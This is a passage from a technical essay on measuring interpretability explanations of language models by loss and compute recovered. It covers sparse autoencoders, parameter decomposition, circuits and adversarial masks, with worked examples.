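When they published, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other report of this measure, the one for GPT-4, and a third doesn't seem to have appeared by October 2026. Researchers still usually report percent recovered against zero ablation. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, defines it as one of its two measures of how faithfully an autoencoder reconstructs activations. SAEBench's developers consider a good trade-off between fidelity and sparsity "necessary but not sufficient", because slightly improving it doesn't always make the autoencoder more useful or easier to interpret.

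Researchers could often add the compute figure with little extra work. *Aligned Training* follows the benchmark's protocol on two models, one of which is Pythia-160M. Evaluating a few of that model's public checkpoints would give a reference curve. The result would have the usual biases of a training curve, but these would be the same for two teams working on the same model.

Expressing the loss as missing compute or a smaller model is harder for models that come without checkpoints or smaller models trained in the same way. Goodfire avoided this difficulty because it had trained the original model itself. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, using 2 billion tokens of text for each.

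### Models trained to be interpretable

The autoencoder and the decomposition both explain a model after training. A developer can instead train a model to be easier to interpret, but that model then needs extra training compute to reach the same capability. The extra compute fits naturally on the same scale, as the fraction of the interpretable model's training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

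In the sparsest of the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, Gao and colleagues allow only about one weight in a thousand to be nonzero. They estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability, so an ordinary model would match them with 0.1 to 1 percent of the compute. Better methods could reduce some of the extra compute, because the present training procedure leaves many neurons unused and the software doesn't take advantage of the zeros. But Gao and colleagues don't expect models with nonzero weights scattered in this way ever to approach ordinary ones in efficiency.

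In return, the sparse models needed circuits only about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss, measured on a set of 20 simple Python tasks. The models are still far from fully understood. The researchers worked through circuits for three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The tenfold loss of compute for the GPT-4 autoencoder looks modest by comparison. But the autoencoder describes only the information at one layer, while the sparse circuits trace a whole computation from input to output, though only on simple tasks.

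*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, reports a much smaller penalty for a different approach. It presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Before scoring the possible tokens, the model passes its internal state through a module containing more than 33,000 named concepts. Each token's score is then an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, concepts the model learned without labels, and a remainder. The module holds about 4 percent of the parameters at this size, but would hold about 89 percent in a model with 10 million parameters.

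Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that interpretability adds a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. But the offset is a change in the exponents of the fitted scaling laws, and curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart, so the result can't be expressed as a constant multiple of compute.

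The fitted estimates of irreducible loss are also hard to take literally. For models that predict one token at a time, adding the module lowered the estimate from 1.86 nats to 1.19, which would mean that the constrained model overtakes the ordinary one given enough compute. The smallest models, in which the concept module is larger than the rest of the network, are probably distorting the fit. The 90 percent confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 0.49 to 1.59 nats, which is too wide for a reliable conversion into compute.

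A check on the full-sized model has the same difficulty. Madsen and colleagues used their small models with the module to predict that Steerling-8B would have a loss of 2.61 nats, but its actual loss was 2.72. Given their estimated floor of 1.94 nats and the Chinchilla exponent, a model on the predicted curve would have reached 2.72 nats with only 37 percent of Steerling's compute. The predicted curve already includes the effect of the concepts, so this gap doesn't measure how much extra compute they require. It does show that the curves are too uncertain at this size to distinguish a negligible increase in compute from a doubling.

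Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of theirs. The models also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate how much extra compute the concept module requires. It does suggest a factor far below the 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models. One reason is that Steerling makes much less of the network interpretable. Its concepts come in just before the final scores, and the layers that compute the concepts are a transformer with ordinary dense weights.

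## Using the scale for circuits that explain one task

Both teams that have published a compute figure measured loss on general text. That doesn't work for a circuit, which covers a single behaviour such as closing a bracket, repeating a sequence from earlier in the text or picking the right name in a sentence. Running only the circuit disables almost everything else in the model, so the loss on general text would be very high even if the circuit explained that behaviour perfectly. Both the loss and the reference curve therefore have to be measured on the task.

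### The procedure

Nobody seems to have published pretraining compute recovered for a circuit, but the method carries over in four steps:

1. Fix the task distribution, which means the sentence templates, the names or symbols that fill them, and the answers that count as right.
2. Run the circuit as a replacement model and measure its average loss on the answers. This is the task loss.
3. Measure the task loss of the original model's checkpoints, or of smaller models in its family, on the same prompts.
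4. Find the checkpoint or smaller model with the same task loss as the circuit. Its share of the original's training compute, or its size, is the result.

The task loss needs a definition. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M gave the right name an average probability of 1.2 percent and the repeated name 2.4 percent. On nearly 99 percent of prompts, its most likely token was neither name.

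The loss can be computed from the probability the model gives the right name out of its whole vocabulary, which here gives at least 4.4 nats, or only from how the model divides its probability between the two names, which gives at least 1.1 nats. An even split between the names would give 0.69 nats. The whole-vocabulary loss also depends on whether the model predicts that a name comes next, which a circuit for choosing between names may not cover. Either definition works if it is used for both the circuit and the checkpoints.

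The next two tables use invented numbers. A model trains for 100,000 steps, and its two-way loss on some naming task changes as follows.

| Training step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss, nats | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The table below lists the losses of four circuits for this task. The compute column uses linear interpolation between checkpoints, and the last column uses a 50/50 guess as the baseline.

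| Circuit | Task loss, nats | Matching step | Compute recovered | Percent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 3,250 | 3.3% | 30 |
| B | 0.25 | 3,875 | 3.9% | 69 |
| C | 0.10 | 12,500 | 12.5% | 92 |
| D | 0.07 | 46,667 | 47% | 97 |

Circuit B is much better than circuit A, but they score almost the same on the compute scale because the model learned most of the task within about a thousand steps. Circuits C and D differ by only 0.03 nats, yet D scores almost four times as high on that scale. The percentage is more sensible here, unlike on general text, partly because a coin toss is a reasonable baseline for a choice between two answers.

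### Skills that appear abruptly

Real skills can appear about as fast. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked four simple tasks as the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In most models, the heads that continue a repeated sequence appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification appeared between 2 and 8 billion. A circuit with half of the naming skill and a circuit with most of it could therefore both match a checkpoint from the first 3 percent of training.

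Dahiya and Blondin traced an important head in Pythia-160M that lowers the score of the repeated name. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the share of its attention on the second mention of that name rose from 1 to 85 percent. Over the same thousand steps, or 0.7 percent of training, the model's general loss fell by only 0.18 nats. The public checkpoints in this period are a thousand steps apart, so a researcher would have to guess the shape of the curve in the region where most circuits would fall.

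Comparing by size has a similar problem. Tigges and colleagues found that all the models except the smallest (70 million parameters) ended training with about the same performance on these tasks. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters also learned indirect object identification more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Pythia-70M got between 30 and 67 percent of answers right on a circuit task, while the four larger models, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all got at least 92.9 percent. A circuit in the largest of these models would therefore match a model between 70 and 160 million parameters, or 5 to 11 percent of the size, whether its accuracy was 70 or 90 percent.

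How early a skill appears also depends on how often the training text requires it. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on ordinary text and replaced a set share of the sequences with examples of the naming task. Without any examples, the model never learned the task and finished at 28 percent accuracy on new names. When examples made up 5 percent of the sequences, it reached 90 percent. At 30 percent, it got every prompt right when the names came from the training examples, but only 76 percent right with new names. If a circuit matches a checkpoint 3 percent of the way through training, that figure therefore mostly reflects when the model learned the skill from its training text, not how much of the model's knowledge about names the circuit has captured. The figure can also change with the names in the test.

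### Task loss that rises before it falls

The general loss of Pythia-160M falls steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. But Dahiya and Blondin report that its accuracy on the naming task, counting only which of the two names it prefers, first drops from near 50 percent to 32 percent at step 2,000 and later climbs to nearly 100 percent. Their experiments suggest that the model first develops heads that copy the repeated name and only later the head that suppresses it. Accuracy on a test of factual recall drops further, from 57 percent at step 512 to 8 percent at step 3,000, before recovering to 92 percent by the end.

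With such a curve, one task loss can match several checkpoints. In the invented example, a circuit with a loss of 0.75 nats matches both step 545 and step 2,750, or 0.5 and 2.8 percent of the compute. If the score is instead the least compute that does at least as well as the circuit, it is zero, because the untrained model's loss is already lower, at 0.69 nats. Zero seems right for a circuit that does worse than random guessing, though reporting 2.8 percent would also fit the usual definition.

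The dip also varies between training runs. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, and the lowest accuracy ranged from 15 to 36 percent. In the Cerebras report, general loss differed by around 0.35 percent between repeated runs, so a task curve from a single run is a much less reliable reference than a loss curve.

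### Logit differences

Researchers who study circuits often report no loss at all. For indirect object identification, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. On a single prompt this converts exactly to the two-way loss:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\text{logit difference}}\right)$$

An average logit difference can't be converted into an average loss. If a circuit has a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts, its average loss is 0.13 nats. If it has 5 on one prompt and −1 on the other, the average logit difference is still 2, but the average loss is 0.66 nats, barely better than a coin toss. Some of Dahiya and Blondin's results show a similar mismatch between logit difference and accuracy. When they replaced the suppressing head's output in the finished 160-million-parameter model with its average, the logit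 difference was 1.13 and the accuracy was 78 percent. When they gave an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model the finished weights of its suppressing head, the logit difference was lower, at 0.98, but the accuracy was higher, at 81 percent.

The choice of measure also changes how complete a circuit looks. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance, which for this task means 80 percent of its logit difference. The fully trained Pythia-160M has an average logit difference of 3.79 in Dahiya and Blondin's tests, so a circuit at the threshold would have 3.03. If every prompt had the average logit difference, the loss would rise from 0.022 to 0.047 nats. The circuit would then keep 80 percent of the logit difference and close 96 percent of the gap between the loss of a coin toss and the model's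 loss, but its own loss would be about twice the model's.

A researcher who wants a compute figure can avoid the conversion by plotting the logit difference over the checkpoints. The match then shows when in training the model had the same average preference as the circuit. This is legitimate to report, but it shouldn't be called pretraining compute recovered.

### Circuits that outperform the model

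A circuit can do better on its task than the full model if it leaves out parts of the model that lower the score of the right answer. Tigges and colleagues recount that the original study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small found attention heads that lowered the score of the correct name. In the Pythia models, the same type of head helps because it mostly lowers the score of the wrong name.

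In an extreme case, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of Pythia-160M's 144 heads at the low point of its training and replaced each one's output at the final position with a fixed average. The logit difference improved by 0.80. A circuit that omitted these heads would score better than the model at that checkpoint, even though the heads are a main cause of the behaviour being explained.

If a circuit has lower task loss than the finished model it came from, no checkpoint of that model may be good enough to match it, and larger models may not help if they all have nearly the same task loss. Reporting "more than 100 percent" would make the explanation sound better than complete. Comparing the circuit's predictions with the model's own, using KL divergence for instance, would be more informative because it penalises a circuit for leaving out the model's mistakes.

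### A bracket classifier and a constant guess

*Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping in activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Redwood Research applied it to a model that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Their most specific hypothesis had a fairly high score, 72 percent, but a very poor loss of 1.22 nats.

Only 26 percent of the test sequences were balanced. A model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

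$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

The constant guess has less than half of the hypothesis's loss. The hypothesis's score looks respectable only because the shuffled-label baseline has such a high loss. If the classifier's own loss is close to zero, a score of 72 percent at 1.22 nats implies a baseline of about 4.4 nats. Shuffled labels disagree with a perfect classifier 38 percent of the time, so the loss on each disagreement is about 11 nats. Against this baseline, the constant guess scores 87 percent and a coin toss scores 84 percent.

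Redwood has also described the final result as 80 percent recovered, but the loss of 1.22 corresponds to 72 percent. With the same baseline, 80 percent would mean a loss of 0.87 nats, which is still worse than the constant guess, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right.

On the other scale, the compute recovered is zero or undefined. The constant guess has only one parameter, so no ordinary model is small enough to be as bad as the replacement. Training curves don't help either, because an untrained classifier that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

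That may be too harsh. The swapped activations make the classifier wrong more often but leave it very confident, and just making its predictions less confident might bring the loss well below 0.573. The hypothesis could therefore contain real information about the classifier that neither scale shows. But a reader who sees only "72 percent" can't tell that a constant guess does better, so any report on a narrow task should include the loss of the best constant guess.

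### Pruning to a target loss

One can also fix the task loss in advance and measure how large a circuit must be to reach it, as Gao and colleagues do for their weight-sparse transformers. In each of their 20 tasks, the model must choose between two possible next tokens in Python code. The usual target is a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 86 percent for the right answer.

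To find the circuit, they attach a switch to every node, which either leaves the node on or freezes it at its average activation over the pretraining text. They train the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of active nodes. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth function instead. The size of a circuit is its number of edges.

Repeating the search for a range of target losses gives a curve of circuit size against loss. Comparing these curves for a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss shows that the sparse model needs a circuit about a sixteenth the size of the dense model's at every target loss tested.

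This avoids the problem with abrupt learning because it uses no checkpoints. All circuits pruned to 0.15 nats in one model would have the same compute recovered on a shared task curve, but their sizes can differ widely. But a fixed target of 0.15 nats is a small shortfall for a model whose task loss is 0.14 and a large one for a model whose loss is 0.01. The switches are also trained on the task itself, while a checkpoint is trained only on general text, so comparing the two would probably favor the circuit.

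The most persuasive evidence for one of these circuits was a correct prediction about the full model's mistakes. The circuit decides whether one or two brackets should close a Python list. After manual clean-up, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole context, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit's task loss on short lists would not have revealed these failures.

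### When a task needs the scale

Vaintrob, who proposed natural degradation, sees no need for a special scale in narrow studies. He writes in *Dmitry’s Koan* that it is fine to run an experiment such as indirect object identification only on the finished model. Such a study looks for one mechanism on a small set of similar sentences, and he thinks it unreasonable to treat reconstruction loss as a direct measure of the study's precision.

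His view changes when someone claims to have "fully" characterised a behaviour. His example is experiments that transplant activations from one phrase to another and damage the model's performance as a side effect. He suggests checking whether the damaged model's loss on the test sentences equals the ordinary loss of some degraded version of the model. This is nearly the four-step procedure above, but with natural degradation in place of checkpoints.

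For a circuit that handles one kind of sentence, it seems better to report its task loss, its accuracy and the loss of a constant guess, which a reader can interpret without a reference curve. A compute figure seems more suitable for a broad task whose loss falls gradually during training, such as predicting all the text in one programming language.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) give an explanation of that kind in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They tried to extract everything that a model uses to process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They used the same 67-million-parameter model as Bushnaq and colleagues. Their method splits the weights into simple pieces only where CSS needs them, and puts the rest of each weight matrix into one catch-all component. During training, they switch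 off the catch-all to varying degrees on CSS, so that the simple pieces have to process the CSS without it, and leave it on for other text.

According to the abstract, extracting the CSS-only submodel took about 7 percent of the compute used for the published decomposition of the whole model. This figure compares the compute used to run the two decompositions, so it does not measure how much pretraining compute the submodel recovers or how well it predicts CSS.

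Vigouroux and Sharkey measure that with KL divergence from the original model. The submodel has 1,638 of the full decomposition's 9,972 pieces. Its divergence is about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 nats on every other language tested. In those other languages, the submodel tends to repeat one token, such as "the" in English. It would therefore score close to zero on general text, but that isn't a flaw, because the explanation covers only CSS.

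The paper gives no compute figure for the submodel, and the divergence isn't enough to calculate one. If the loss gap on CSS were also about 0.6 nats, the submodel would give the right token 55 percent of the probability that the original gives. On the general-text curve, a gap half that size meant only 8 percent of the compute, but CSS is more repetitive than most text and the model may have learned it on a different schedule. Calculating the real figure would require the submodel's cross-entropy loss on CSS and the losses of the original model's checkpoints on the same files. Anyone with the checkpoints could do this with very little compute.

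## Whether equal loss means an equal share of the computation is understood

When Gao and colleagues spliced their autoencoder into GPT-4, the resulting model had the same loss as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. They offer this figure only as a way to judge how good a loss is, and don't claim that the autoencoder explains about 10 percent of what GPT-4 computes.

Inferring from equal loss that an equal share of the computation is understood assumes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute contains about a tenth of the mechanisms. It also assumes that the replacement's extra loss comes from mechanisms the explanation lacks, not from harm done by inserting the replacement, and that two models with the same loss behave alike. Finally, it assumes that somebody understands the parts the replacement still contains.

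### Skills learned in order of frequency

Training compute is a number of arithmetic operations, and the number of mechanisms a model learns may not grow in proportion to it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a theory that connects the two. They suppose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate units, or "quanta", such as a fact or an algorithm, and that a model either has a given unit or lacks it. This section calls these units skills.

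Some skills help with more predictions than others, and the theory says that a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. It also says that their frequencies follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. The reducible loss of a model with the first *n* skills is then that amount times the total frequency of all the skills it lacks. Adding up those frequencies gives

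$$L_n - E \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where *E* is again the irreducible loss. The average loss falls along a smooth curve even though the model acquires each skill abruptly.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It mixes 500 small problems whose frequencies follow a power law. In each problem, the network must predict whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Small networks learned individual problems suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while their average loss fell smoothly.

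The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and clustered them by which weights affected each prediction. Many clusters showed a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicted −1.08. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of only once. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

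Michaud and colleagues write that if the theory is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its skills. The share of skills an explanation covers would then be a reasonable definition of the share understood.

### From compute to a share of skills

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model's size limits how many it can hold, and the number of skills is proportional to size. Solving the loss formula for the replacement gives

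$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This is the formula derived earlier for equivalent model size when the training data shrink along with the model. Under these assumptions, if a replacement is equivalent to a model a third the size of the original, it has a third of the original's skills.

The share of compute differs from the share of skills. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, so learning *n* skills takes a number of training steps proportional to *n* to the power 1 + α. A compute-optimal model also has to grow in proportion to *n*, so its compute is proportional to *n* to the power 2 + α. The table shows the share of skills a model would have after using a tenth of the compute, for α = 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues, and α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia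 with a curve that has no floor.

| Reference curve | Share of skills, α = 0.34 | Share of skills, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| The original's own training curve | 18% | 12% |
| Compute-optimal models | 37% | 33% |

A figure of 10 percent of the compute could therefore mean 12 percent of the skills or more than a third of them, depending on a reference curve that OpenAI hasn't published.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The Chinchilla constants show the same discrepancy, at least in the better fit. The theory predicts a data exponent of α/(α + 1), which is 0.25 for the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, compared with a fitted 0.28, and 0.26 for those of Besiroglu and colleagues, compared with a fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* also describes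 an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills grows in direct proportion to training steps, so 10 percent of the compute on a model's own training curve would give exactly 10 percent of the skills. But the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

### When an explanation misses common skills

All of these conversions assume that the explanation lacks the rarest skills, as a smaller model would, but an explanation can miss more common skills. The table below is for an original model with 1,000 skills and α = 0.34, assuming that nothing else affects the loss.

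| Skills the explanation misses | Share of skills it has | Loss gap as a multiple of reducible loss | Equivalent model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 rarest | 50% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Every second one, from the second most common down | 50% | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| Only the tenth most common | 99.9% | 0.16 | 64% |
| Only the most common | 99.9% | 3.6 | 1.2% |

An explanation with half of the skills can have an equivalent size of 50 percent or 0.7 percent, and one that misses a single skill can have an equivalent size almost as low as 0.7 percent. For a given loss gap, an explanation misses the most skills if it misses the rarest, because missing each of those adds the least loss. So if the quantization model holds and the replacement gets no outside help, the equivalent size is the smallest share of the skills that the explanation could have.

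There are reasons to expect autoencoders to miss skills out of order. They are trained to reconstruct activations, so they mainly learn whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which may not be what matters most for predicting text. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary along a curve or surface instead of being on or off. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by covering such a surface with more dictionary items, possibly at the expense of rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that trained autoencoders do cover surfaces in this way. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned separate items for the final digit, each activating once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

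The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has a different bias. Its training objective penalizes each use of a piece of the weights more heavily if that piece is active often, in order to break up pieces that serve several unrelated functions. Nobody has shown that the decomposition leaves out the same things a smaller model would have failed to learn.

### What ordinary models with equal loss share

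Ordinary models seem to learn in a consistent order. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined checkpoints of six models from Meta's OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had the same loss. If a 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on a token after a tenth of its training, larger models had also stopped improving on it. Loss predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of a model's size.

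However, Xia and colleagues found that models' losses followed their general loss less closely on texts generated to be likely under the smallest model and unlikely under a 30-billion-parameter one. These texts were grammatical but made little sense, and larger models had higher losses on them.

Later work extends the result to models that differ in other ways but were trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that even large differences in architecture have little effect on the relation between training loss and loss on other tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes that stretched limited data in different ways all fell on a single curve relating loss to downstream performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which the relation also held when the tokenizer changed. Models trained on different data can have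 equal loss but differ in ability, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports for a range of open models.

Models with equal loss can also respond differently to further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with a loss of 2.71 nats did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a loss of 2.61. The two differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training.

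This evidence supports using a reference curve, since the choice of ordinary model to represent a given loss makes little difference. It doesn't show that a replacement model resembles the ordinary model it matches, because no training run produced the replacement. Researchers could test the resemblance by comparing the two token by token or on benchmark tasks. If the replacement failed on common words but still recalled obscure facts, its equivalent size would be a poor guide to what it contains.

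### Missing knowledge or damage

A smaller model has a higher loss because it never learned some things. A replacement may have a higher loss because the explanation omits something, or because the inserted values disrupt layers that would otherwise work. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing in ablations also applies here. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues tested are a clear case of disruption, because the same transcoders did far worse when their inputs were altered activations.

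Gurnee (2024), in *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether an autoencoder's errors are worse than their size would suggest. Using autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, he replaced each activation with its reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

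Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that autoencoders tend to shrink activations. Rescaling the true activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, and correcting the reconstruction's length didn't help. The second was that errors build up from one token to the next. When he replaced the activation at only a single token, the reconstruction was still more than twice as harmful as the random point.

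It isn't clear what explains the remaining harm. One commenter suggested that the result might be good news. An error made of real features greatly changes a few of the directions that later layers read, while a random change in a space with hundreds of dimensions hardly affects any of them. Another commenter asked whether the autoencoder lacks some features, and Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. In that case the excess harm would come from missing knowledge. His experiment shows that the size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect, but it doesn't explain why.

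*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the error differently, finding that a linear formula can predict about half of it from the original activation. The paper suggests that the rest may be of a different kind, and proposes that some of the error is "introduced" by the autoencoder. It also finds that larger autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly as smaller ones do, so a bigger dictionary doesn't remove the difficulty.

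### Rescaling and fine-tuning as controls

The simplest way to look for damage is to divide all the replacement's logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest loss on separate text. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident without changing their order. A single number can't supply missing knowledge about language, so any part of the gap it removes came from miscalibrated confidence.

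Suppose that a replacement predicts one of two tokens with 90 percent probability each time, but is right only 70 percent of the time. Its loss is 0.76 nats. Dividing its logits by 2.6 lowers the probability to 70 percent and the loss to 0.61 nats without changing which token it predicts. Small corrections can matter when loss is converted to compute. For the invented 2.00-nat model used earlier, reducing a gap of 0.176 nats by 0.05 would raise the equivalent share of compute from 5.3 to 11 percent.

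The original and the comparison models need the same treatment, because training may have left them miscalibrated too. Neither of the teams that published a compute figure seems to have reported this control.

Brief fine-tuning can recover more of the loss. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders to reconstruct activations, as usual, then continued for another 25 million tokens with an objective that also rewards matching the original model's predictions. The extra training closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Using the Chinchilla exponent, an autoencoder whose loss first matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute would then match one trained with 15 to 29 percent. It would be odd to conclude that researchers now understood up to three times as much of the model.

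*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the autoencoder fixed and makes small trained changes to the language model around it, closing 30 to 55 percent of the gap. Karvonen found that once he had used one such method, the others added almost nothing, which suggests that they all fix the same error. A very small change to the autoencoder, limited to two directions, gave more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. A change that simple can hardly contain much new knowledge about language, so this part of the gap was probably damage.

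The other part is harder to classify, because fine-tuning an autoencoder can also change which information it keeps. A cleaner control would train only the layers after the autoencoder. If the autoencoder replaces the whole residual stream at every position, those layers can't recover the information it dropped. Any improvement must then come from using the remaining information better or from learning more about the text. Giving the original model the same extra training would show how much the second contributes.

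Karvonen's results come close to this. Small adapters placed after the encoder, which turns an activation into dictionary coefficients, gave about 60 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. They closed roughly 12 to 30 percent of the original gap, enough to raise a score of 10 percent to between 13 and 18 percent. The rest of the gap could be missing knowledge or damage that a small adapter can't repair.

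### Equal loss with different predictions

Two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes, because the loss is an average over many contexts and doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability among the wrong tokens. Suppose half of a text is recipes and half is code, with only two possible tokens at each position. The table shows an original model and two replacements.

| Model | Probability of the right token in recipes | Probability of the right token in code | Average loss, nats | KL divergence from the original, nats |
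|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Replacement A | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Replacement B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both replacements have a loss gap of zero, so both would score 100 percent on either scale. Replacement A is close to the original model, but replacement B is good at code and bad at recipes, the reverse of the original. Only the KL divergence shows this difference. Gurnee also argues for KL divergence, because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all the tokens.

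The example works because the original is badly wrong about code. If *t* stands for the true probability of each token in a given context, *p* for the original's and *q* for the replacement's, then

$$\text{loss gap} - \text{KL divergence} = \sum_i (t_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For a perfect predictor, *p* equals *t*, and the divergence and the loss gap agree. They can differ more for a weak model, whose mistakes are part of what a researcher may want to explain. The two measures often move together. For the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained, both follow a power law in the reconstruction error, though this pattern can break if the number of active items changes after training.

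*Causal scrubbing* argues for keeping the loss because some of what a model does is noise. Matching every probability would require explaining the outputs of a randomly initialised network, which isn't doing anything interesting. A commenter on Gurnee's post made a similar point about changes in the probability of tokens that are neither likely nor correct, but agreed that one might want to explain cases where a model is confidently wrong. Gurnee replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely under the original model.

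The loss can help explain why a model predicts text well, but understanding what the model will do, including its errors, requires the replacement's KL divergence from the model. To adapt the compute scale for this second purpose, a researcher could measure each checkpoint's KL divergence from the finished model and find the checkpoint that diverges as much as the replacement does. Replacement B would score badly on that scale.

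### The decomposition under hostile masks

The loss is also an average over the settings that a researcher chooses to test. The claim that switching off unimportant pieces hardly changes the output nearly holds for random masks. But Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful masks, adjusting them step by step to push the output as far as possible from the original output. The search could change pieces only to the extent that they were unimportant according to the explanation.

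| Steps of search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original, nats | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

The model's generated text still makes some sense after 20 steps, but after 160 the divergence is more than twice what uniform guessing could produce. The decomposition recovers 27 percent of the compute under random masks but would recover none under these masks, so supposedly unimportant pieces can still severely damage the model's predictions.

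Bushnaq and colleagues use a fake decomposition to explain why such a strict test matters. For every text in a dataset, one could invent a piece that reproduces the original model's output on that text, and call it important only there. Running only the important pieces would recover 100 percent of the loss and of the compute. But the pieces would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works, and one could construct them without examining its internals. Measuring the loss on new text would expose this extreme case, but might miss a milder one, in which the decomposition splits a general mechanism into many specialised pieces that still work on similar text. Switching unimportant pieces partly on exposes the milder case, because the pieces interfere with one another.

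They don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every attack. A determined search can exploit small random effects in parts of the network that play almost no role, and rejecting every explanation with this weakness would mean rejecting good ones. They admit they have no satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest requiring enough to withstand the changes somebody would realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also expect that decompositions can be made much more robust than theirs are so far.

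### What a score leaves out about understanding

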